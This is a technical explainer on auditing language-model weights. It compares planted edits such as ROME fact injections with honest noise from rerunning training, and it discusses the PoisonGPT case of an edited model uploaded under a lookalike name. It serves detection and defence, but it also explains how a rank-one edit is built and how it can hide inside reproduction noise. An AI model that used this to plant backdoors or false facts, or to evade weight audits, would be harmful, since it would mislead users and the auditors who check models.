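# Planted weight edits and honest reproduction noise: comparing their size and structure

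## What is being compared, and how a weight difference is measured

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a file that stores all of them at one point in training. When a developer releases a language model, people usually download the last checkpoint of the run. Anyone who has the file can change the weights and pass the result on. One way to look for such a change is to subtract one checkpoint from another and study the difference. This is hard because someone who retrains a published model from its own data and code almost never gets the same weights. A small deliberate edit can therefore be hidden among differences that have an innocent cause.

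Weight differences in an honest reproduction come mostly from rounding. Computers round after nearly every operation, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit. A graphics processor splits a long sum over thousands of parallel lanes, and a different processor splits it differently. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a framework's "deterministic mode" guarantees the same result only on one machine. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so tiny discrepancies grow into different weights.

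### The matrices in a checkpoint

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An embedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns every token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it twice. Donaghy and colleagues write the two steps as

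h = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x))

output = h + MLP(RMSNorm(h))

where x is the incoming vector and RMSNorm rescales it to a standard size. The attention step brings in information from other tokens and uses four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each other token counts, the value matrix extracts what that token contributes, and the output matrix writes the total back into the vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Its up-projection stretches the vector to a greater length, a nonlinear function acts on the stretched version, and the down-projection brings it back to the original length. Many recent models put a third matrix, the gate, beside the up-projection.

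Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, has 24 layers with seven such matrices each, 168 in all. In each layer, the query and output matrices are 896 × 896, the key and value matrices are 128 × 896, and the three MLP matrices are 4,864 × 896 or 896 × 4,864. The MLP therefore holds nearly 88% of the entries in a layer. The model also has embeddings, which can be large. In Open-1B, trained by Donaghy and colleagues, embeddings account for about a third of the 1.61 billion weights.

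### Why anyone would retrain a model to check it

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish closed models, which people can only query, from open-weight models, whose final checkpoint is public, and open-source models such as OLMo and Pythia, whose data and training recipe are public as well. Only with open-source models can an outsider repeat the training run to check whether the released weights came from the declared data. The developer, or someone with access to the files, may have secretly added other data, a bias or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on). A client who pays another firm to train a model has the same worry. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) covers that case, where the auditor also cannot simply check that the weights are equal, because two types of GPU can produce different weights from the same data order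 and random seed.

Open-1B avoids reproduction noise by forcing every sum, random draw and data batch into one fixed order on all hardware. The developers published a checkpoint every 100 steps so that auditors can replay any single training step and require a bit-for-bit match. Donaghy and colleagues call it the first fully auditable open-source language model. When a model is trained in the ordinary way, an auditor has to allow for some difference between the replayed and original weights, even if the developer was honest.

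*PoisonGPT* demonstrated how little effort the tampering takes. Huynh and Hardouin took GPT-J-6B, an open six-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact in it with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that adds a rank-one matrix to a single weight matrix. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon and otherwise answered normally. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test concerning toxic language, was within 0.1% of the original's, but a toxicity test should not be expected to react to a false claim about the moon. They uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main public model hub, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real one. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the fake page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not disclose that the model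 had been altered, and Hugging Face disabled the repository after its makers went public. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics*, which dates the work to 2023, treats it as a prime example of fact injection. Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from, so they had a commercial reason to stress that retraining cannot settle where a model came from. The other sources do agree with them on the narrower point that a rerun will not reproduce the weights.

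### Noise plus edit

Take one weight matrix. Call the suspect model's version S and the version in the reference model R. The difference matrix is D = S − R. Suppose that S was an honest matrix H until someone added an edit E, so that S = H + E. Then

D = (H − R) + E = N + E

where N, the noise, is everything that would separate the two models if nobody had tampered. The auditor sees only D. The split is clean when someone edits or fine-tunes a finished model. It is less clean when the poison was in the training data from the start, because then H never existed and one can only imagine the run that would have produced it.

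How hard it is to find E depends on what R is. PoisonGPT was the easy case because the genuine GPT-J was on the same hub under the correctly spelled name. If the pre-edit copy is available, R equals H, N is zero and D is the edit. Any non-zero entry in D then shows that the file changed, although an innocent conversion to a different number format would also leave small differences.

A second auditor has the base model, meaning the network before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions). N is now the whole legitimate fine-tuning update. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that the updates were 1% to 13% of the size of the weights. The auditor also needs to check that the base is the fine-tuned model's true parent, because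 otherwise the difference could be between two unrelated networks. When Altaf compared the fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B with the released base model of that name, the cosine between their weights was 0.00, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The true parent was a checkpoint from the end of an earlier training stage, published only as a side branch, and its cosine with the fine-tuned model was 0.995.

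If the only reference is an independent reproduction, N is reproduction noise, which is very large. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, retrained a one-billion-parameter model from the same seed, and the new weights were further from the original weights than a file of zeros would be.

Finally, there may be no reference, in which case the auditor can't measure D and has to rely on the suspect's behaviour and internal activity. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to separate edited facts from unedited ones, using the hidden states and output probabilities a model produces when prompted for a fact. Edits made with ROME stood out because the model became unusually confident about them, while edits made with MEND and MALMEN left subtler traces in the hidden states. The classifier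 can detect an edit only if the auditor prompts the model for the edited fact.

### Four measures of a difference

The first measure is size. The Frobenius norm of D is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖D‖ = √(Σ dᵢⱼ²)

The norm of a weight difference is hard to interpret without knowing how large the weights are, so *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) divides it by the norm of the original matrix, giving ‖D‖ / ‖R‖. Chang and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole model by treating all its weights as one long vector. Their relative L2 distance is the distance between two such vectors divided by the length of the reference vector. Their same-seed rerun ended at 1.34, compared with 1.42 for two runs with different seeds.

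The other three measures describe shape, and none of them changes if every entry of D doubles.

Sparsity is the fraction of entries that are exactly zero. For a matrix with m rows and n columns,

sparsity = (number of entries with dᵢⱼ = 0) / mn

If N is zero, an edit confined to a few weights leaves the difference at zero for nearly all the others. Rounding also produces zeros, at weights nobody chose. Developers usually store released weights in bf16, a format that keeps eight significant binary digits. A weight near 0.01 can then move only in steps of about 0.00006, and saving the file erases any change smaller than half a step. In two late training stages of OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that 39% and 52% of the update's entries were exactly zero. In a first round of his own fine-tuning runs, which kept the weights in bf16 throughout, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed.

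Rank takes more explaining. Any matrix splits into a sum of simple pieces,

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

in which every u and v is a vector of length 1, the u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ … are the singular values. A single piece acts on an input x by measuring how much of x lies along v and adding that much of u, scaled by σ. The largest singular value is thus the greatest stretch that D can give to any input of length 1. The rank of D is the number of singular values that are not zero, and a rank-one edit has just one.

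Counting non-zero values is a poor test in practice because, as Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, note, a tiny perturbation can change the count. Add the faintest noise to a rank-one edit and the sum will normally have full rank. The stable rank avoids this by weighing the pieces instead of counting them:

stable rank = ‖D‖² / σ₁² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

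The stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and is exactly 1 for a rank-one matrix. If each singular value is half the one before, a matrix of any size has full ordinary rank but a stable rank below 4/3. Ipsen and Saibaba show that stable rank lacks some of the convenient properties of rank. In particular, the stable rank of a sum can exceed the sum of the stable ranks, which cannot happen with ordinary rank. One therefore cannot recover the stable rank of the edit E by measuring that of the total difference D and subtracting a typical value for the noise N.

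The last measure, layer share, says where in the network the difference lies. For matrix number k it is that matrix's part of the total squared norm:

layer share = ‖Dₖ‖² / (‖D₁‖² + ‖D₂‖² + …)

The shares add up to 1, and a layer's share is the sum of its matrices' shares. A natural baseline for a matrix's share of the difference is its share of the weights. One down-projection in Qwen2.5-0.5B contains about 1.2% of the entries in the 168 matrices, so it would hold about 1.2% of a difference spread evenly over them. If an edit changes only that matrix and N is zero, the matrix's share is 100%.

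### Two matrices of the same size

In two example 100 × 100 difference matrices, every entry has magnitude 0.01. The entries are all positive in the first matrix, while a coin toss decides the sign of each entry in the second. Both matrices have a Frobenius norm of exactly 1, because each has 10,000 entries whose squares are 0.0001. Neither contains a zero. If both sit in the same place in otherwise identical models, their layer shares are also equal.

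The two matrices have very different singular values. The first equals uuᵀ, where u is a vector of length 1 whose hundred entries are all 0.1. Its only nonzero singular value is σ₁ = 1, so its stable rank is 1. Multiplying u by this matrix gives a vector of length 1, because the hundred contributions to each output entry all have the same sign. With the second matrix, the contributions mostly cancel, and the output has length about 0.1.

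A better-chosen input does about twice as well, and no input does much better than that. The reason is the Bai–Yin law, which Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, states loosely as follows: the largest singular value of a random m × n matrix with independent entries of variance 1 is close to √m + √n. The law requires entries with mean zero and a finite fourth moment, conditions spelled out in *Risk of the Least Squares Minimum Norm Estimator* (2019), and random signs meet them. It is exact only in the limit of large matrices, but it is already close at this size. With entries of 0.01 in place of 1, it gives

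σ₁ ≈ 0.01 × (√100 + √100) = 0.2

and a stable rank of about 1 / 0.2² = 25. So the two matrices have equal norm and equal sparsity, and their stable ranks are 1 and 25.

Stable rank also misses some differences in structure. A matrix with one entry of 1 and 9,999 zeros has the same norm as the constant matrix and the same stable rank of 1, but sparsity distinguishes the two.

The figure of 25 is a quarter of the full rank. Altaf's general formula for the stable rank of structureless noise is mn / (√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the maximum for square matrices and 49% for the long MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Differences between untrained models match the formula to within 0.01, but differences involving trained models fall well below it. An ordinary instruction-tuning update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, with no planted edit, had an average stable rank of 0.097 of the maximum, against 0.436 for noise.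 The mismatched OLMo pair, two networks that share only their design, had 0.077 against 0.336, almost the same as the genuine update's 0.080. A stable rank far below the random-sign value is therefore no evidence of tampering, and an auditor needs to know what N looks like for models produced by real training runs.

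## How far apart honest reproductions end up, and in what pattern

A same-seed rerun is the most faithful reproduction an outsider can attempt. It starts from the same initial weights and uses the same data in the same order, so only hardware and software can cause differences. Even so, the rerun by Chang and colleagues ended almost as far from the original as a run with a different seed.

### From a rounding error to a different model

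Suppose a processor keeps eight significant binary digits, as bf16 does, and adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003. The next number after 1 in that format is about 1.0078. If the processor adds from left to right, it gets 1.003 and rounds it to 1, then does the same again, so the answer is 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. Training software usually keeps more digits during a long sum, which reduces the discrepancy but doesn't eliminate it.

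Sums of this kind produce the gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the model's prediction error). The software computes the gradient in a backward pass, from the last layer to the first. Each entry adds up contributions from thousands of tokens, and a GPU's parallel threads can deliver them in a different order each time. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found in one test that this changed the output of a single operation in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, by 0.003%. Users can turn off this variation in cuDNN, but doing so reduces speed by about 15%.

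The optimizer then turns the gradient into a weight update. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's recent typical size, so a weight with a small gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient. If a gradient entry is so close to zero that rounding determines its sign, two runs can move the same weight in opposite directions.

After that first update the runs compute their gradients at slightly different points. Let δ be the gap between the two weight vectors, η the learning rate (which scales each step), and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. For plain gradient descent and a small gap, one more step gives

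δ_new ≈ (I − ηH) δ_old

In a direction where the loss curves upward with curvature h, a gradient descent step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh, so the gap shrinks as long as the learning rate η is not too large. In a direction where the loss curves downward, the factor is 1 + η|h| and the gap grows. The loss of a purely linear classifier never curves downward, but the loss of a network with a hidden layer can.

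Summers and Dinneen trained image classifiers repeatedly, changing one initial weight in each run by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. The linear models all made the same predictions on the test set, but with a single fully connected hidden layer added, accuracy varied across runs with a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points.

Summers and Dinneen's main experiment used a 14-layer network with about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 copies and held the other sources fixed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 points with new initial weights, 0.22 with cuDNN's ordering effects alone, and 0.21 with the one-bit change. In all three cases, pairs of models disagreed on between 10.5% and 10.7% of test images, so the size of the initial disturbance hardly mattered. In one pair that differed by a single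 bit, the accuracies after three passes through the data were 41.27% and 30.85%, though both finished near 90%. Summers and Dinneen compared predictions and internal representations but did not measure how far apart the weights were.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how training amplifies a small difference between two networks when every other source of randomness is removed. They trained a network up to some step, copied it, added a small perturbation to one copy, and trained both to the end on identical batches. Changing as little as one weight reliably sent the copies to different solutions if the change came early in training, but not if it came later. Wider or shallower networks and a slower increase of the learning rate at the start made training more stable, but did not eliminate the early instability.

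Kwok and colleagues also used the loss barrier to judge whether two solutions were really different. The barrier is how far the loss rises, along the straight line between the two sets of weights, above the level expected from the losses at the two ends. If there is no barrier, the two networks lie in the same low-loss region, and averaging their weights gives a working model. Barrier and weight distance were correlated in some of their settings but not in general, so a large distance does not by itself imply a large difference in what the networks compute.

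The two studies seem to disagree about timing, but they disturbed training in different ways. Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, then switched on a source of randomness and left it on until training finished. They found nearly as much variation at the end as if it had been on from the start. Kwok and colleagues perturbed the network only once. A real reproduction has new rounding errors at every step, so in that respect it is closer to Summers and Dinneen's design, although some of the randomness they used, such as reshuffled data, was much coarser than rounding.

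### Two reruns of a one-billion-parameter model

The evidence on weight distances between full training runs of a language model comes from Chang and colleagues. They repeated a run from DataDecide, a public suite that includes three one-billion-parameter runs on each of 25 training datasets. Each run reads 100 billion tokens in 69,369 steps, and a single seed sets both its initial weights and its data order. Chang and colleagues trained the chosen run twice more with the same seed. The original ran on the developers' machines, while the reruns used H200 GPUs and library versions that could not match the developers' exactly. Each rerun took about four days on eight GPUs. No deterministic mode was switched on for any of these runs.

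This comparison depends on the seeds matching, which Chang and colleagues checked. The initial weights of each rerun exactly equalled the released initial weights in all 99 tensors (the separate matrices and vectors in the file). To check the data order, they relied on a model doing slightly better on text it has just seen. For a smaller model with the same seed, the loss on the 50 batches before a released checkpoint was about 0.30 lower under the reconstructed order than under any other order they tried.

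Chang and colleagues looked at the start of training with three short runs, two on one machine and one on another with the same type of GPU. After step 1, between 93 and 96 of the 99 tensors already differed between runs, though the relative L2 distance was only 0.0000025. In the training log, which prints four digits, the gradient's size first differed between steps 4 and 6, and the loss between steps 7 and 26. By step 100 the distance was 0.019 for the pair on one machine and 0.020 across machines. They suspect that the differences come from the routine that computes the backward pass of attention, because it adds up its terms in no fixed order, but they did not isolate it.

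From step 1 to step 100 the distance grew by a factor of about 7,600. Steady exponential growth would need to be 9% per step to match that, while growth with the square of the step number would give a similar factor of 10,000, so these two endpoints are not enough to distinguish the two patterns. Neither could continue for long. At step 2,500 the first rerun's distance from the original was 86% of the distance between two released runs with different seeds. It was 94% at step 35,000 and 94.4% at the end. Kwok and colleagues likewise found no exponential growth over a whole training run. Most of the separation happens in the first few percent of training, after which the distance is close to its ceiling.

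The table gives the distances, including an earlier comparison that Chang and colleagues made with models of 150 million parameters.

| Pair of models | Size and step | Relative L2 distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and first rerun, same seed | 1B, final | 1.34 | 0.110 |
| Original and second rerun, same seed | 1B, final | 1.34 | about 0.10 |
| First and second rerun, same seed | 1B, final | 1.32 | about 0.13 |
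| Two released runs, different seeds | 1B, final | 1.42 | 0.0004 |
| Two reruns on the same type of hardware, same seed | 150M, step 1,250 | 1.12 | about 0.37 |
| Released run and rerun, same seed | 150M, step 1,250 | 1.15 | about 0.34 |
| Released runs and rerun, different seeds | 150M, step 1,250 | 1.41 | about 0.01 |

The cosines without "about" are measurements. The others follow from the distances by the formula below.

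Using the same hardware barely reduced the distance between runs. The two one-billion-parameter reruns, which shared code, software and GPU type, were 1.32 apart, while each was 1.34 from the original. An auditor with exactly the developer's machines could therefore expect almost no reduction in noise from that alone.

The models still perform alike. Loss on held-out text, which the models did not train on, was 2.6489 and 2.6522 for the two reruns and averaged 2.6551 for the three released runs. The typical spread between seeds is 0.0125. Average benchmark scores were 58.1% and 57.8% for the reruns and 57.9% for the released runs. The smaller models varied more during training. Chang and colleagues predicted that the rerun's perplexity, a standard measure derived from the loss, would stay within 1% of the released run's on all eleven test sets, but at step 10,000 it differed by up to 4.7%.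 They trained a second copy to find out why. Their two copies differed from each other by as much or more, so they had underestimated the noise.

The runs do differ in more detailed behaviour. Chang and colleagues gave all the models the same safety training, then measured how often each one complied with each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests presented in a way meant to get past a refusal. After correction for sampling error, two models' compliance rates across prompts correlated at 0.814 if they were built on runs with different seeds, 0.844 if they were built on different runs with the same seed, and 0.985 if they were built on the same run. Sharing a seed therefore raised the correlation much less than sharing a run did.

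### Why the distance stops near √2

The ceiling comes from geometry. Take two weight vectors a and b with the same length r and the cosine c between them. Then

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2r²(1 − c)

relative L2 distance = √(2(1 − c))

Unrelated vectors of equal norm have a cosine near zero, which gives a relative distance of about √2, or 1.414. In a billion dimensions, the cosine between random vectors is typically about 0.00003. The different-seed cosine of 0.0004 is tiny but larger than that. Some shared component would be expected because every run starts its normalization weights at exactly 1. For the same-seed pair, a cosine of 0.110 gives √1.78 = 1.334, close to the reported 1.34. The reported distances, 1.34 for the same seed and 1.42 for different seeds, are both slightly higher than calculated, as would happen if the runs' norms were not quite equal.

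So the rerun does retain something of the original. The projection of the rerun's weights onto the original's has 11% of their full length, or 1.2% of their squared length. This overlap could be a remnant of the common initial weights or something both runs learned before they separated, and a cosine over the whole model is not enough to distinguish the two.

This noise easily hides a planted edit from an auditor who compares only total size. Suppose someone plants an edit whose norm is 1% of the norm of the model's weights, in a direction unrelated to the noise. Squared lengths add, so the distance rises from 1.34 to √(1.34² + 0.01²) = 1.34004. Honest same-seed pairs already range from 1.32 to 1.34, and an edit would need about 23% of the norm of the weights to produce that gap.

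### When the seed is not what the label says

PolyPythias is a suite of fifty pretraining runs built around the Pythia models. Some of its 160-million-parameter models are labeled "weight-seed", which is supposed to mean that they have new initial weights but the original data order. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the released weight-seed models did not use different initialization seeds. For their comparison, they had to train two replacements and reproduce Pythia-160M so that all the models came from the same training environment.

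If nothing else changed between those released runs, they are closer to same-seed reruns than to the different-seed runs their label implies. The distance between them does not measure the effect of new initial weights. Someone estimating reproduction noise could make the opposite mistake by treating two runs with different initial weights as a same-seed pair. Chang and colleagues' check catches both errors, because the correct seed reproduces the released initial weights exactly, whereas every wrong seed they tried matched only the normalization weights.

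The replacement models also give indirect evidence on whether starting from the same weights has a lasting effect. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a "teacher" model acquires a preference for some animal and then writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trains on the numbers and sometimes picks up the preference. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia run, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of trials. The figure was 47% with the same initial weights and a different data order, and 16% with different initial weights and the same order.

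The DataDecide models did not show this apparent effect of shared initial weights. Among them, the rate was 37% for models with the same initial weights and different training data, and 48% for models with different initial weights and the same data. Chang and colleagues trained one run that shared only the original's initial weights and another that shared only its data order. Neither shared factor detectably raised the correlation between models on jailbreak prompts. On this evidence, an auditor should not count on a shared seed to keep two full training runs recognizably related.

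### Copies fine-tuned from one base model

Two honest models end up much closer together when they start from the same finished base model. Chang and colleagues post-trained their base models with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The post-training seed controlled only the order of the examples. They report these distances as plain L2, not divided by the norm of the weights.

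When they repeated both stages on one base model, the results were 6.40 apart with the same seed and about 34 apart with a new one. Reusing the seed removed four fifths of the difference, compared with about 6% in pretraining. This fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialized ones. However, Kwok and colleagues also found that stability varied greatly between tasks, and that in some cases more pretraining made a language model less stable.

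To save time, Chang and colleagues switched the first training stage to a different software setting for dividing work among the GPUs, which gave them a nearly pure test of summation order. They concluded from the software's code that both settings use the same arithmetic and differ only in how they order and group the sums. They trained twelve models under each setting. Corresponding models were 8.97 apart on average, about a quarter of the effect of a new seed, with a range from 7.43 to 10.31. The distance varied with the base model, even though the recipe was identical. The models in each pair were indistinguishable in behaviour, with a corrected correlation of 0.9999 on the jailbreak prompts.

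They also reproduced the post-training of OLMo 2 1B, whose developers had released both stages. On the first attempt they started from the main branch of the repository, the same wrong parent that Altaf's comparison revealed, and ended up 4,955 from the released model. With the right parent, the distance after supervised fine-tuning was 15.6, compared with 47.9 between two of their own runs with different seeds. They then ran DPO from the developers' own fine-tuned model, using the developers' seed. The result was 1.72 from the released model, only slightly more than the 1.67 between two identical runs on their own machines.

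The failed attempt lets us put these figures on the earlier scale. If its two unrelated networks had equal norms, the distance of 4,955 between them is √2 times the norm, so the norm is about 3,500. On that estimate, a new fine-tuning seed moves the weights by about 1.4% of their norm. Repeating the fine-tuning elsewhere with the same seed leaves a difference of about 0.4%, and an exact repeat of the short DPO stage leaves about 0.05%. These estimates come from one model, but the differences are between a hundred and a few thousand times smaller than after a fresh pretraining run.

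### The pattern of honest differences

Of the four measures, Chang and colleagues report a figure only for size in the same-seed reruns. They also report the cosine and the number of tensors that differ at step 1, but not singular values, the fraction of exact zeros or a breakdown of the final distance by layer. The expected shape of the noise is therefore partly deduced, and an auditor would need to check the deductions on real pairs before relying on them.

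The count at step 1 shows that the difference starts out spread over nearly the whole network. The only tensors still equal were normalization weights in the last blocks, plausibly because these weights start near 1, where the number format is coarser. In a 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 1 are at least 64 times as far apart as they are near 0.01, so rounding the new weight is more likely to erase a tiny discrepancy in the update. Position may matter too, since the backward pass reaches the last blocks first, before many rounding errors have accumulated. By contrast, an edit placed in one matrix of a finished model changes only that matrix.

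For the layer shares at the end of training, the distance formula applies to each matrix separately. If matrix number k has about the same norm in both runs, and the cosine between the two versions is cₖ, then

‖Dₖ‖² ≈ 2(1 − cₖ) ‖Rₖ‖²

When all the cosines are near zero, each matrix contributes to the total squared distance in proportion to its squared norm in the reference. The auditor can therefore predict each matrix's share from the reference alone. This is a better baseline than entry count, because a small matrix with large weights contributes more than its size would suggest.

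The formula also shows that different patterns across the matrices can produce the same overall cosine of 0.110. With equal norms, the overall cosine is an average of the cosines of the separate matrices, weighted by their squared norms. Every matrix might have a cosine of 0.11, or the embeddings might hold a third of the squared norm and have a cosine of 0.33 while the other matrices have a cosine of zero. In the second case, the noise in the embeddings would be visibly smaller than the baseline even without a planted edit.

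Rank is harder to predict, because the noise probably changes character during training. At the first step it consists of rounding errors, which have no obvious reason to line up. Later it consists of differences between two learned solutions, and learning adds structure to the weights. In a layer that computes y = Wx, each token contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient, the product of a column vector (the error at the output) and a row vector (the input). A batch adds up many of these matrices, and if their inputs share a common direction, the sum will be strong in that direction. Adam then rescales each entry separately, which changes the spectrum, so the rank of the final update can't be inferred from the rank of the gradients alone.

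At the end of two nearly unrelated runs, D = S − R contains the structure of both models. Suppose that S and R each have a Frobenius norm of 1 and a largest singular value of 0.4, so each has a stable rank of 1 / 0.16 = 6.25. If their strongest directions are unrelated, D has a Frobenius norm of about √2 and a largest singular value of still about 0.4, which gives a stable rank of 2 / 0.16 = 12.5. That is twice the value for either model but only half of the 25 for a random 100 × 100 matrix. The low stable rank that Altaf found for two unrelated OLMo networks is consistent with this. The same-seed reruns, with a cosine of only 0.110, should give a similar result, and some of the strongest pieces of D will then just be the reference's own strongest pieces with the sign reversed.

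Part of the distance may also come from the order of the hidden units. Reordering an MLP's hidden units, with matching changes to the up-projection, the down-projection and any gate, doesn't change the function the network computes, but the original and reordered weights can be about √2 apart. Kwok and colleagues therefore also measured distances after searching for the reordering that best aligns two networks.

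Something similar seems to hold for directions inside the model. Chang and colleagues found a refusal direction in each model, the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and on harmless instructions. Removing that direction makes the model comply far more often. Removing a direction taken from a model with another pretraining seed had practically no effect. After they rotated that direction with a map fitted to the two models' activity on the same texts, removing it had on average 90% of the effect of removing the model's own direction. The map relied heavily on the formatting tokens that every prompt contains, so the result doesn't show that whole networks are rotated copies of one another, but it suggests that subtracting raw weights can exaggerate the differences between what two honest runs have learned.

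Some parts of the weights may agree exactly even after a long run. A row of the input embedding receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the training data. If a token never occurs, only weight decay, which shrinks weights by a fixed proportion at each step, can change its row. Two runs with the same seed start with identical rows and shrink them identically, so the row of D is exactly zero, and a later edit to the embedding row would stand out however noisy the other weights are. This does not hold when the seeds differ, because the rows start from different random values. It also does not hold in models that use one matrix for both input and output, because the output step lowers the scores of all tokens that did not come next, so even tokens that never occur receive a gradient.

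Rounding in storage can also produce exact zeros, but these should be rare for full reruns. If both files use bf16 and the weights follow a bell curve, two independent weights round to the same stored value about once in 1,100 cases, whatever the width of the curve. A correlation of 0.11 raises this to about once in 1,000. Altaf's OLMo training stages had far more zeros because those models started from the checkpoint he compared them with.

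Fine-tuned copies of one base model fall in between, depending on how far they have moved. The distance of 1.67 between the two identical DPO runs, for example, would be roughly 0.00005 per weight if spread evenly over a billion weights. Since bf16 values near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, two weights there that differ by 0.00005 would round to the same number more than half the time. A large fraction of exact zeros in the difference between two files is therefore a sign that they share a recent ancestor, but not by itself a sign that someone has confined an edit to the remaining weights.

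## Factual edits of rank one and low rank

ROME, the method behind PoisonGPT, edits only one matrix. If an auditor has no clean copy to subtract, the chance of finding the edit depends on its size relative to the matrix. This relative size varies a good deal between models.

### How ROME writes a fact into a matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restored the original internal state at one point at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them.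 At that token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6, although the effect was clear only when they restored about ten neighbouring layers together. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

ROME treats the down-projection W of one such MLP as a store of keys and values. The key k is the activity of the MLP's hidden units at the subject's last token, and the value v = Wk is what the layer adds to the token's vector. To change a fact, ROME has to make the matrix return a new value v\* for the key k\* of the chosen subject. The update is

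ΔW = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

and in the notation used so far, ΔW is the edit E.

ROME computes k\* by putting the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the hidden activity at the name's last token. It finds v\* by using gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when substituted for the layer's output at that token. The search also penalizes any change in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris still describes it as a tower. No weights change during this search. The difference v\* − Wk\*, called the residual, is what the edit must add to the matrix's current output for k\*.

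The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over many ordinary keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. It shows which directions of hidden activity are common. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the common directions and stretches the rare ones, so the edit acts mostly on activity that other subjects seldom produce. The denominator is a scalar that sets the size of the edit. Multiplying ΔW by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves v\* − Wk\*, so the edited matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*.

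The formula comes from a least-squares problem. Let K hold the old keys as columns and V their values. If pretraining left W with the smallest possible error ‖WK − V‖², then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Now require the new matrix Ŵ to satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* and otherwise keep the error as small as possible. The condition adds one term with an unknown vector Λ:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. The requirement Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ. Real pretraining doesn't solve this least-squares problem, but the edit still maps k\* to v\*.

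### The shape and size of a single edit

ΔW is a column vector times a row vector, so all its rows are multiples of (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. Its rank and stable rank are both exactly 1. The difference from a clean copy is zero in every other matrix, so the edited matrix has a layer share of 100%, though it holds only about 0.7% of GPT-2 XL's weights. Nearly every entry in that matrix changes a little, so the difference is not sparse there. After rounding to bf16, the difference is only approximately rank one.

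For a column times a row, the Frobenius norm is the product of the two lengths. Writing r for the residual,

‖ΔW‖ = ‖r‖ · ‖C⁻¹k\*‖ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) = ‖r‖ / (‖k\*‖ cos θ)

where θ is the angle between k\* and C⁻¹k\*. Any matrix that turns k\* into r must have a norm of at least ‖r‖ / ‖k\*‖. ROME exceeds this minimum by the factor 1 / cos θ, the price of avoiding the common directions.

A small example shows how much using C can enlarge the edit. Suppose keys have only two directions, C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and k\* = (1, 0.1). Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.01, 0.1), cos θ is about 0.2, and the edit is about five times the minimum size. In return, an ordinary key (1, 0) picks up half of the residual, compared with 99% under the smallest possible edit. An editor may therefore accept a larger edit to limit side effects, or ignore C if only a small norm matters.

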